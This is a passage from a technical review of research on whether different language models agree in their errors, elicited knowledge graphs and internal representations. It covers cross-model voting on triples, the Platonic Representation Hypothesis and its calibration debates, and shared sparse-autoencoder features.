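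The researchers tested 15 open models from five families on five sets of true-or-false judgements. They took each model's verdict from its text output and from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on its activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models matters much more than whether they belong to the same family.

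Using activations instead of text answers lowered joint acceptance from 13.3% to 9.1% because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text answers, so reading activations would not make two models more independent.

How reliable agreement is also depends on the material. On three tests of reading comprehension and sentiment, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text outputs were typically false. On Geometry of Truth, a set of short factual statements, the figure was under 3%. Of the five sets, this one most closely resembles triples. The models' errors were correlated there too, but there were few of them.

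In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models the same fixed evidence for each of 300 real-world claims. In one procedure, some models proposed quotations for or against a claim, and an "auditor" decided what each quotation showed. The researchers then measured how far this procedure and a single Qwen 27B judge agreed, beyond chance, in which claims they got right and wrong. This agreement (kappa) was 0.43 when Qwen 27B was also the auditor and 0.54 when the auditor was Google's Gemma 4 31B. The confidence intervals overlap, so the study provides no evidence that the auditor from another family was more independent of the judge.

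When the models judged claims on their own, Qwen 27B and Gemma agreed with a kappa of 0.78, compared with 0.52 for two Qwen models of different sizes. Qwen 27B and Gemma gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. Many of these errors seem to reflect caution, because both models often found the evidence insufficient when the human fact-checkers had accepted it. If models like these voted on which triples to keep, their shared caution would lead them to delete true triples more often than keep false ones.

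### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between models can be useful even if agreement proves little. When two models give different birthplaces for the same person, at least one is wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a system that runs many models on the same software tasks, treats agreement as weak evidence of correctness and disagreement as a strong reason to check. The system's developers tried a second model only to save money, but it exposed a faulty translation that the system had already accepted.

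*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how well such a warning works. One model answers a question, and a second model computes the probability of each token in that answer. If the first model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, the second may give "1942" a low probability, which flags the answer as a likely error without needing an answer key.

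AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. MMLU and TriviaQA test knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. On MMLU, the second model's surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's uncertainty. The table compares the second model's surprise with two signals that need more computation, for pairs of models that differ in accuracy by more than five percentage points.

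| Warning sign | MMLU | TriviaQA, with source text | TriviaQA, from memory | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model finds the answer surprising | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model gives a different answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| First model's ten answers vary in meaning | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Of these tests, answering TriviaQA questions from memory is the most similar to eliciting triples. On that test, asking one model ten times worked about as well as asking a second model once. All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters.

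The method fails when the two models have the same gaps. When Qwen 7B checked Mistral 7B's answers on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than a coin toss, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate. On TriviaQA with source text, the warning generally worked better when the second model was much more accurate than the first. On MMLU, the difference in accuracy had no clear effect.

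A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. In one group of results on the science questions, a model's answers largely agreed in 77% of cases, and 48% of those were wrong. Keeping only the triples that recur across several crawls of one model would therefore remove its occasional errors but keep its consistent ones.

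### What a vote does to a merged graph

Some builders of knowledge graphs already use votes among models. *ChronoMedKG* (2026), a medical graph, requires at least two models to agree on a triple, and *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) requires two out of three. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) keeps a triple only if two models from different families both label it correct. This removed 1,843 triples and kept 6,157, but the counts do not show how many of the removed triples were true.

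In these projects, the models extract or check triples using documents, whereas an elicited graph comes from a model's memory. The studies of correlated errors above did not examine elicited graphs either. They used multiple-choice questions and tasks in which models judge statements, so their results can only suggest what would happen if researchers merged several models' graphs.

The table below shows an invented case with three models, in which the chance that a model's graph contains a triple depends only on the type of triple. One merged graph keeps every triple from the three graphs, and the other keeps only triples that appear in at least two of the three.

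| Type of triple | Chance of being in one model's graph | Kept if one graph is enough | Kept if two are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and well known | 80% | 99% | 90% |
| True but obscure | 20% | 49% | 10% |
| False but widely believed | 60% | 94% | 65% |
| False, an occasional slip | 2% | 6% | 0.1% |

The vote is very good at removing occasional slips. It should catch GPT-4.1's error about McKinley's congressional district, for example, because another model is unlikely to pick the same wrong number by chance. But the vote also keeps most widely believed falsehoods and discards most obscure truths. The merged graph therefore contains fewer errors overall, but famous subjects dominate it even more.

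Evidence from computer code suggests that voting across models removes some kinds of falsehood far better than others. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied models' references to non-existent parts of software libraries in the programming language Rust. Of the invented references to modules (named sections of a library), 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions. A rule that accepts anything two models agree on would therefore keep more than half of the false modules. The models wrote this code freely, so the study is closer to a crawl than the multiple-choice tests are, but software modules may not be typical of facts in general.

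Asking models to confirm each other's triples creates another problem because models tend to answer yes. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the text outputs of two models both accepted 30.2% of false statements before the researchers corrected for this tendency, and 13.3% afterwards. Agreement is probably better evidence when each model produces the triple without seeing it first than when both approve it on request.

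The loss of true facts could be large. Jourlin (2026), in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, gave eight models 181 questions that another model had repeatedly failed. The best of the eight answered 17.7% correctly, but at least one model was right on 31.5%. The individual scores imply that when any model was right, fewer than three of the eight were right on average, so requiring a strict majority would usually have rejected the right answer. Jourlin chose these questions for their difficulty, and they require combining several facts, so the loss would be smaller on an ordinary set of triples.

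Models can also list very different things when they work from the same documents. In *FinGREAT*, Mehra, Routledge and colleagues (2026) asked models to find passages in 300 company filings that fit a fixed list of 11 accounting relations. The Jaccard similarity between the passages found by open and proprietary models was only 12% to 34%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 31B together found 16,734 different passages, but agreed on both the passage and its relation in only 4,577 cases. Requiring agreement would have discarded 73% of the combined list, whether or not the passages were relevant.

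In an elicited graph, a missing triple is even weaker evidence against a fact, because the crawl may never have reached the subject. *LLMpedia* found that, among claims that could be checked against Wikipedia, those about unshared subjects were nearly as accurate as those about shared ones, which suggests that a vote could discard many correct claims. A vote should therefore count only models that were asked about the subject, and it should treat a conflicting answer differently from no answer.

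It would be safer to keep every triple, record which models produced it and use disagreement to decide what to check. Jourlin tried something similar with questions instead of triples, using a system that asked one model five times and passed the question to a second model if the answers varied too much. This raised accuracy from 46% for a single model to 55%, while a vote among several models reached about 44%.

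A graph can also reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired statements with their opposites, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models accept both sentences, they share an error. Similarly, if two models' graphs both give a person the same two birthplaces, at least one of the shared triples is false. The check misses any falsehood that the models state consistently, such as when both graphs give only one birthplace and it is wrong.

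## Do models organise their knowledge in the same way internally?

Two language models given the same text usually match closely in which passages they represent as similar. Most research has made the harder comparison between language models and vision models, which match much less closely. That research stems from a bold 2024 claim that capable neural networks are all converging on the same representation of the world.

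### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different tasks and even on different kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and sentences correspond to the shadows, and a model that learns enough from either should represent the world in much the same way.

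Part of Huh and colleagues' argument is that fewer representations work for a model that has to perform many tasks than for one that performs a few, and that a larger model is more likely to find the best of them. They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world in which every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. If one model learns which pictures occur close together in time and another learns the same for sentences, both assign the same similarity to any two events. That similarity depends on how much more often the events occur together than chance would predict.

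Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and no picture fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. The proof therefore does not apply directly to real models, and the case that they organise knowledge in the same way rests on measurements.

Their best-known measurement used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models, and better vision models also shared more with the language models.

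The scores were low, reaching only about 0.16 out of 1. At that score, two models shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. If we treat the neighbours as edges in two graphs, the Jaccard similarity is 0.16 ÷ (2 − 0.16), or about 0.09. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

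They also suggest that larger models should hallucinate less, since these models would be converging on an accurate picture of the world. But more accurate models also tend to give the same wrong answers, so some of their growing similarity could come from shared mistakes.

### Does the trend survive calibration?

Gröger and colleagues asked whether larger models agree more or only appear to because their greater width and depth inflate the scores. They repeated the comparison on 204 pairs, each made up of a language model and a vision model, and calibrated the scores against shuffled data.

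The correction lowered CKA's correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which rotates one model's activations onto the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. It stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after the correction, so the models seemed to agree on which items are neighbours but not on how near they are.

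Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. A correlation of 0.45 still indicates a trend, and researchers have since questioned whether the correction itself weakened it.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to the choice of layers. In shuffled data, the highest CKA score usually comes from layers whose activations vary along many directions, which may not be the ones that agree best in the real data. If the chance score from these layers grows faster with model size than the real score does, calibration can remove or reverse a genuine trend. The table shows the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score with vision models.

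| Language model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead chose the middle or last layer in advance, the trend in calibrated CKA kept the same direction in all four model families. They conclude that whether the overall layout converges remains an open question.

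Neither side's trends are very secure. The LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families each had only three sizes, too few for a statistically significant trend. The results also depend heavily on how the activations are prepared. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before comparing models. Without clipping, the trend at the middle layer of BLOOMZ reversed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for shared neighbours, the measure that had survived calibration.

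### Links and distances

You and colleagues saw another problem with the contrast between neighbours and CKA, which is that it changes two things at once. Shared neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA covers the whole layout and depends on distances. They separated the two with a two-by-two design:

| | Which items are linked | How far apart linked items are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Shared nearest neighbours | The same links, weighted by agreement in distance |
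| Global | Shared edges of the minimum spanning tree | The same edges, weighted by agreement in distance |

The study compared 12 language models from the BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with 17 vision models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions. All 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model shared more links than chance would predict, both locally and globally. On both measures, agreement generally rose with the size of each model.

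They then required the distances to agree as well, more strictly at smaller values of the tolerance τ.

| Tolerance τ | Local agreement remaining | Global agreement remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

As τ shrank, larger models lost more and more of their advantage, and statistical tests confirmed this at both scales. Local and global agreement differed clearly only under very strict settings. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of the pairs still agreed locally more than chance would predict, compared with 40.2% globally.

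The pattern held for distances that, unlike ordinary straight-line distance, took account of how the data spread around each item. With these distances, about 3% of the agreement remained at τ = 0.01. The pattern also appeared in 143 pairs that each matched a language model with a model for videos or single video frames. Every pair shared more links than chance would predict, and the trend again flattened as the distance requirement became stricter.

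Still, the distances in the two models are not very different. The 85.6% at τ = 1 suggests that the length of a shared link typically differs by very roughly a sixth between them. Some of that similarity is automatic, because a shared link joins items that are close together in both models. I therefore think larger models are more alike in which items they place close together, but not correspondingly more alike in the exact distances.

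The minimum spanning tree captures local as well as "global" structure. It always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest way to connect the item to any other. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the tree edges shared by vision and language models. The remaining edges are bridges between small clusters. Vision and language models shared more of these bridges than expected by chance in 93% of pairs at the middle layer and in all pairs at the last layer, but there was no established trend with model size. The models therefore share some larger-scale structure, but most of the evidence that their agreement grows comes from nearest neighbours again.

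Neighbour graphs and spanning trees built from activations keep the links between items but drop the distances, so they record the part of the organisation on which models agree most. Adding distances as edge weights would probably make two models look less alike, even with the same items and activations.

### Why links might agree when distances do not

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that models learn the same attributes for each item but weight them differently. For example, one model might give most weight to a poodle's "animal" attribute and another to its "pet" attribute. Items that share many attributes with a poodle would stay close to it in both models, but the exact distances would differ. Bangachev and colleagues prove that this happens if each item has few attributes, the attributes point in nearly unrelated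 directions and there is little noise.

The training objective can have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of learners on the same relationships in a small artificial world, but the two learners in each pair used different formulas for scoring their errors. None of the 96 pairs agreed on the full order of distances among eight test items with up to about 270 million training examples, but 94 did with 17 billion. The distances themselves never matched, and even with far more data the largest gap was still about a third of the average distance.

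In this artificial world, one learner's distances are a stretched version of the other's, so every neighbour stays the same. For real vision and language models, Shi and colleagues tried to convert one model's distances into the other's, first with a straight line and then with any curve that preserved their order. The curve explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than the line, so the models must differ in the order of many distances as well as their size.

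Training settings can affect how closely even two runs of the same model agree. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of runs of a simple linear network agreed closely on neighbours or distances, whatever the amount of data. With weight decay, they agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples. Image networks followed the theory only in part. Weight decay again brought the distances into agreement, but with enough images the neighbours agreed without it. A mismatch in distances may therefore reflect how developers trained two models more than what the models learned.

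### Coarse agreement and fine agreement

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, which is a fairly broad neighbourhood. In a set that small, the nearest items to a picture of a car may be pictures of other vehicles, and two models can share those neighbours simply because the set contains nothing more similar.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by adding millions of other pictures and captions as possible neighbours. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the share of neighbours in common fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. Both models found closer matches in the larger set, but usually different ones. A vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. The score stayed stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1%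 of candidates instead of the nearest ten. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

This seems to contradict Gröger and colleagues, who found local agreement but little global agreement. The two results are largely compatible if "local" means the nearest 1%, which is coarse in a large set. Shi and colleagues increased the number of pictures from 256 to 16,384 and measured how quickly agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell. They note that some decline is expected, because the ten nearest neighbours are closer when there are more pictures.

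| Models compared | Typical fall each time the number of items doubled |
|---|---|
| A vision model and a language model | 33% |
| Two vision models | 14% |
| Two copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds | Under 1% |

The score for a comparison of activation graphs depends on both the number of concepts and the number of neighbours per concept. A comparison with ten neighbours among 1,000 concepts is closer to one with 1,000 neighbours among 100,000 concepts than to one with ten neighbours among 100,000.

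The upward trend may also have levelled off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, against DINOv2. They extended the trend line from the original study's models to newer models that did better on tests of science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. The line predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than their average would have. The trend partly held for tests of plain text prediction and everyday language understanding. The researchers kept the vision model fixed, so stronger vision models might still raise alignment scores.

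### Comparing language models with each other

The design used by You and colleagues would work equally well for two language models reading the same sentences, but all their pairs combine text with pictures or video. The closest evidence on language models alone comes from the comparisons that other researchers used as a reference.

Koepke and colleagues gave six language models descriptions of photographs from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of images. They ranked each model's distances between descriptions within a class, then correlated the rankings between models. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.98, even between models from different families. Vision models from different families reached about 0.82 on the ordering of the whole collection, and vision–language pairs reached only 51% to 58% of the highest agreement between vision models.

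So language models agree far more than a score of 0.16 suggests. The test may be easy, however, because the descriptions ran to as many as 500 words, and two that share many words will probably be close together in almost any language model. The descriptions also cover what a photograph shows, which is quite different from facts about people, places or events. And because the measure uses ranks, the distances themselves may not match.

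A high rank correlation also doesn't guarantee that the graphs match. In the sets with one million and 15 million items, pairs of models for the same kind of input, including two sizes of OpenLLaMA, shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours. If each link between neighbours is counted as an edge, the two graphs have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.21 to 0.45. Correlations use all the distances, most of which are between items that are far apart, while a neighbour graph depends on small differences in distance among the closest items.

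Agreement is also uneven across concepts. Bangachev and colleagues gave common English words to language models and to text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search, and compared neighbours in groups of 500 words, from the most frequent to the least. Agreement fell steadily as the words became rarer. The decline was roughly in line with 1 ÷ √frequency, which is how sampling error normally shrinks as data accumulate. The trend remained when they used only single-token words or only words of one type, such as nouns.

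Similarly, in the elicited graphs, repeated crawls agreed more about popular entities than obscure ones. If researchers choose familiar concepts, both kinds of comparison will probably overstate how much models agree in general. In an analysis of 435 pairs of representations, Bangachev and colleagues found that agreement was higher when both representations came from text and when even the model with less training text had a lot of it. The models they analysed had at most four billion weights, so it is uncertain how well these patterns hold for the largest current models.

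### Comparisons with human-made graphs

Another approach is to compare each model with a human-built knowledge graph. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) does this for 21 models from the BERT, GPT, OPT and Pythia families. The paper uses three sets of knowledge graph embeddings, which give each Wikidata entity a list of numbers based on its links to other entities.

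They matched 20,000 common English words to Wikidata entities. They used 16,000 of the pairs to find the rotation that best maps a language model's word vectors onto the graph's vectors, then tested it on the other 4,000. With the best combination, an OpenAI embedding model and the graph embedding TransE, the correct entity was among the 50 nearest more than 60% of the time, compared with 1.25% for random guessing.

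Larger models mostly scored higher. Trend lines fitted for each model family, mapping method and number of neighbours sloped upwards in about 97% of cases for two of the graph embeddings and 88% for the third. But the result depends somewhat on the mapping method. With ridge regression, which is more flexible than rotation, scores dropped for some of the largest models, perhaps because their longer vectors contained more noise.

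The match also varied with the type of word. For the OpenAI model and TransE, the success rate was 81% for words with a single meaning and 68% for words with four or more. For OPT-6.7B, it was 53% for common words, 38% for places and 26% for people's names. The word lists may differ in size, which would affect the scores. But people and places make up much of an elicited graph, so the main figure, which is for common words, may overstate the match for them.

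Christiansen and colleagues take the results as strong evidence that language models organise concepts much as people do. The results show that text alone contains a good deal of the structure in Wikidata. They are weaker evidence of how far the models agree with each other, because two models could each place 60% of the words correctly and fail on different ones. The standard is again fairly coarse, since the rotation only has to put a word among the nearest 50 of 4,000 candidates. The later work on the Platonic hypothesis avoids the first problem by comparing models directly, but it lacks a human-made reference that would show whether the shared structure is correct.

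### How many features do models share?

Models that arrange items alike could still build those arrangements from different features. To examine this, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of activations from language, text-embedding, vision and combined image–text models. They then compared each item's nearest neighbours across pairs of models, using both the original activations and the sparse features. The neighbours usually matched more closely with the sparse features, especially when one model handled text and the other pictures. The few exceptions were mostly pairs that handled the same kind of input.

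They also paired the features of two models one to one, choosing the pairing with the best overall match. The match was thousands of standard deviations better than for shuffled data. This rules out chance but does not measure how much the models share, since even a small overlap can be highly significant in a large data set.

The size of the overlap between language models depends heavily on the method used to measure it. In the comparison by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the average best correlation between Pythia and Mamba was only 0.02 lower than between two Pythia models trained from different seeds. By this measure, replacing a transformer with a state-space model (which carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention) makes little more difference than retraining the transformer from a different seed.

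These are averages of each feature's best match, so they don't measure what percentage of features the models share. SharedSAE comes closer to measuring this. For a typical token, its four models had 59 of 128 active features (46%) in common, so any two of them must have had a Jaccard similarity of at least about 0.30. However, training encouraged the models to share this dictionary, so the result may not hold for features learned separately.

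A low percentage of shared features would be hard to interpret if the features were learned separately. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule, two large autoencoders for the same Llama model shared only 30% of their features. If Llama and Qwen also shared 30% under that rule, that would not be evidence that the two models differ.

The number of exclusive features is even less informative, because Jiralerspong and Bricken set it in advance and the original type of crosscoder produced counts that were far too high.

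Individual exclusive features are more convincing, because researchers can test what they do. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the three main examples from models of different designs, in Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS. These features concern political attitudes or the refusal of copyrighted material, and none represents a body of facts that the other model lacks. This may be partly because the researchers were looking for differences that matter to safety auditors. It would be useful to know whether a crosscoder could also find a feature for, for example, a field of medicine that only one model has learned.

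### A comparison outside language

Kendiukhov applied the same analysis to Geneformer and scGPT, the two models of gene activity in single cells. Their designs differ a good deal. Geneformer receives a list of genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives the activity levels themselves.

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Dictionary size at each layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
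| Active features in total | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Variation in activations reproduced | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| Features linked to a known biological category | 52.4% | 31.0% |
| Groups of co-active features per layer | 7.8 | 6.3 |

In both models, nearly all the features fall into a few groups per layer. Geneformer's dictionary is more than twice as large but has only slightly more groups, which suggests that the number of groups doesn't depend only on dictionary size. The total number of features depends almost entirely on Kendiukhov's settings, which gave each autoencoder four features for every number in the model's activation vector.

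The difference in recognisable features is harder to explain because it could come from how the models represent genes or from the cells analysed. The Geneformer analysis used 2,000 cells from a single leukaemia cell line, while the scGPT analysis used 3,000 cells from immune, kidney and lung tissue.

These figures compare only the general shape of the two sets of features, and would look the same even if the groups in one model had no counterpart in the other. Measuring how many features the models share requires matching them individually. They can't be matched by direction, because the two models use different coordinates. Even within Geneformer, only 2% to 3% of the features at one layer point in nearly the same direction as a feature at the next. It would be better to run both models on the same cells and match features that respond to the same genes.

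## Would a shared graph show a shared representation?

Even if two models' elicited graphs overlapped as much as two crawls of one model do, the models might not represent the world alike. Inferring a shared representation from the overlap requires four assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold: (1) the overlap comes from the models, not from the prompt or the matching software; (2) models that state the same facts also have similar activations; (3) similar activations stand for the same things; and (4) the models became similar by learning about the same world, not by copying the same web pages or each other.

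### From the same statements to the same activations

A model's outputs can determine its activations, but only under strict conditions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that score each possible answer by multiplying a vector for the input with a vector for the answer, as the last layer of a language model does. If two such models give exactly the same probability to every answer for every input, and their vectors spread in all available directions, then a linear map turns one model's input vectors into the other's. The models can still differ in which items are nearest neighbours, because a linear map can stretch a space as well as rotate it.

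Models whose output probabilities are close but not equal may have input vectors that no linear map relates. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of such models with arbitrarily close probabilities. The construction works because when a model puts nearly all the probability on "Florence", its output hardly depends on whether "Florence" lies near "Rome" or near "Oslo" inside the model, so two models can differ in this and still give nearly identical outputs. An elicited graph is even weaker evidence of a shared representation, because it usually records only the answers and not their probabilities.

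Earlier layers have even more freedom. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse simple linear networks with one hidden layer, which compute W₂W₁x from an input x. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The output stays the same, but the hidden activations change from W₁x to QW₁x. One example uses weights chosen to arrange the hidden activations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, without changing the network's answers.

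Training can remove most of this freedom. Braun and colleagues show that in networks with the smallest weights that solve the task, the similarities between hidden activations depend only on the training data. Networks that tolerate small random changes to their weights must also have activations that reflect the task, but networks can tolerate noisy inputs or do well on new examples without having such activations. Two models may therefore have similar internal representations partly because training favoured solutions with small weights. This fits the finding by Shi and colleagues that penalising large weights can bring separate runs of simple networks into agreement.

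Inferring a shared graph from a shared representation is safer in one respect. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that if two representations are similar for reconstructing the input, they are also similar for every task whose answer the input determines. But this result applies to information that could be read out of the activations, which a model may never output. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) concludes that measures of output similarity and measures of activation similarity cannot generally be expected to correlate.

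### Four possible cases

Two models can match on either kind of graph without matching on the other, so there are four possible combinations. The table illustrates each one with two invented models that are asked which country Dante was born in.

| | Activation graphs agree | Activation graphs differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Elicited graphs agree** | Both models answer Italy, and both get there through Florence. | Both answer Italy. One recalls it directly. The other infers it from two facts, that Dante was born in Florence and that Florence is in Italy. |
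| **Elicited graphs differ** | Both link Dante to Florence and Florence to Italy, but one declines to answer questions about people. | One links Dante to Florence and answers Italy. The other links him to Spanish poets and answers Spain. |

No study has built both kinds of graph for a set of models, but some measurements come close to particular cells.

The best candidates for the top left are models trained on the same text. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained small models of three designs: a transformer, the state-space model Mamba and the recurrent network RWKV. After the first 80 training steps, the log-probabilities that any two of them gave to words in ordinary sentences correlated at 0.93 or more. Their features are probably similar too, judging by Wang and colleagues' comparison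 of Pythia and Mamba. However, word frequency, short word sequences and similarity to the context could explain up to 98% of the variation in the log-probabilities. Models could reach 0.93 mainly by learning which words are common, so the correlation is little evidence that they learned the same facts.

The top-right case depends on the bridge entity, which here is Florence. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) looks for bridge entities in a model's activations because the answer alone does not show whether the model combined two facts or had stored the combined fact. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models form an internal representation of the bridge entity when they infer the answer, but not when they use a memorised shortcut. The survey describes one experiment in which removing the shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three.

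Knowing both facts does not guarantee the inference either. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their reasoning mode off. They answered only 37% to 64% of two-step questions from memory, although they knew every fact involved. They answered at most 12% of questions with four or more steps. Two models could therefore share all their one-step triples and still differ on many triples that follow from them.

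Different models can also use different components to recall the same kind of fact. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, took 100 facts that a model completed correctly, added noise to the subject's name and restored one component at a time to see which brought the answer back. The early MLPs (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) mattered most in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, while early attention mattered most in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. One way of cutting off Qwen's attention had hardly any effect, and only zeroing five consecutive layers confirmed the pattern. A graph of which features feed into which might show this difference between models, but a neighbour graph might miss it.

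The bottom-left case has more direct support. In *Paths Not Taken* (2025), 21.7% of a multilingual model's factual errors seemed to come from translation. The model produced the right answer in English partway through its layers, then output a wrong one in the language of the question. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) trained models on two separately tokenised copies of English, which are like two languages to a model. The models arranged the two copies very similarly, but knowledge learned in one transferred to the other only when training also brought corresponding tokens to nearly the same internal position.

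Models can have similar activations even on problems they fail to solve. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), four base models had a CKA of 0.96 on problems that none of them solved and 0.83 on problems that all of them solved.

### From the same activations to the same meaning

One has to specify how much the models share before asking what a shared representation means. Shi and colleagues arrange the tests of agreement in a lattice, in which one test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. For example, equal distances guarantee equal neighbours, but the reverse is not true. Neighbour sets and spanning trees lie on separate branches, so agreement on one does not imply agreement on the other. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a claim at the top of the lattice, while its best-known evidence, shared neighbours, lies near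 the bottom. Elicited graphs are outside the lattice because they do not come from distances between activations.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even a perfect match between patterns of similarity cannot settle what a state represents. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's "disjunction problem". If an activation occurs for dogs and also for horses in poor light, its causes alone do not determine whether it means "dog" and is sometimes wrong, or means "dog or badly lit horse" and is always right.

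Landau and Keren look for the answer in a state's function, meaning what the rest of the system does with it. Some theories of this kind tie function to biological evolution, which would exclude language models, but Nicholas Shea's version also allows functions that arise through learning. Suppose two models both link "whale" to "shark", but later layers use the link to answer questions about habitat in one model and about size in the other. On this view, the link has different content in each model, even though both graphs show the same edge.

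Landau and Keren cite as evidence Gröger and colleagues' calibration results, which Shi and colleagues have since called into question, but the disjunction problem does not depend on those results. Landau and Keren also accept a modest version of the convergence claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. That may be enough for an auditor, who mostly needs to know whether a feature does the same job in both models.

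### Rival explanations of agreement

Suppose that two models do agree, inside and out. There are at least five possible reasons, and several may apply at once.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A common world | Models agree about true facts even if they learned from separate texts, or from pictures. They agree less about falsehoods. |
| Overlapping training text | Agreement rises with the number of shared documents and includes errors found in those documents. |
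| Training on other models' outputs | A model agrees most with the models it learned from, including on their peculiar mistakes. |
| The same objective | Models trained to predict the next token resemble each other more than they resemble models trained for another task on the same data. |
| Artefacts of the method | Agreement changes with the prompt, the measure or the model that matches the entities. Some of it appears in untrained models. |

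Bangachev and colleagues put their account of shared attributes into a formula, which helps to show why the first two explanations are hard to separate. A model's vector for an item X is

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η

Z, the only part of the formula that all models share, records the item's attributes as ones and zeros. M gives the weight of each attribute, A gives its direction in the model, and η is noise. Subtracting each model's average vector and rescaling the result consistently increased agreement between models, which suggests that some apparent divergence is a removable bias. But the formula assumes a common Z. A poodle would have the attribute "dog" whether the models learned about real dogs from separate sources or read the same sentences about them.

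In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) provide the cleanest test of overlapping text. They trained 40 models with 310 million weights each, some on English alone and some on English plus one of eight other languages. After using 3,000 common words to rotate one model onto another, they compared the positions of 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as where "wedding dress" falls between red and white. In all 32 comparisons, the difference between a bilingual model and an English-only model was larger than the difference between English-only models with different seeds, though the margin was uncertain for some languages.

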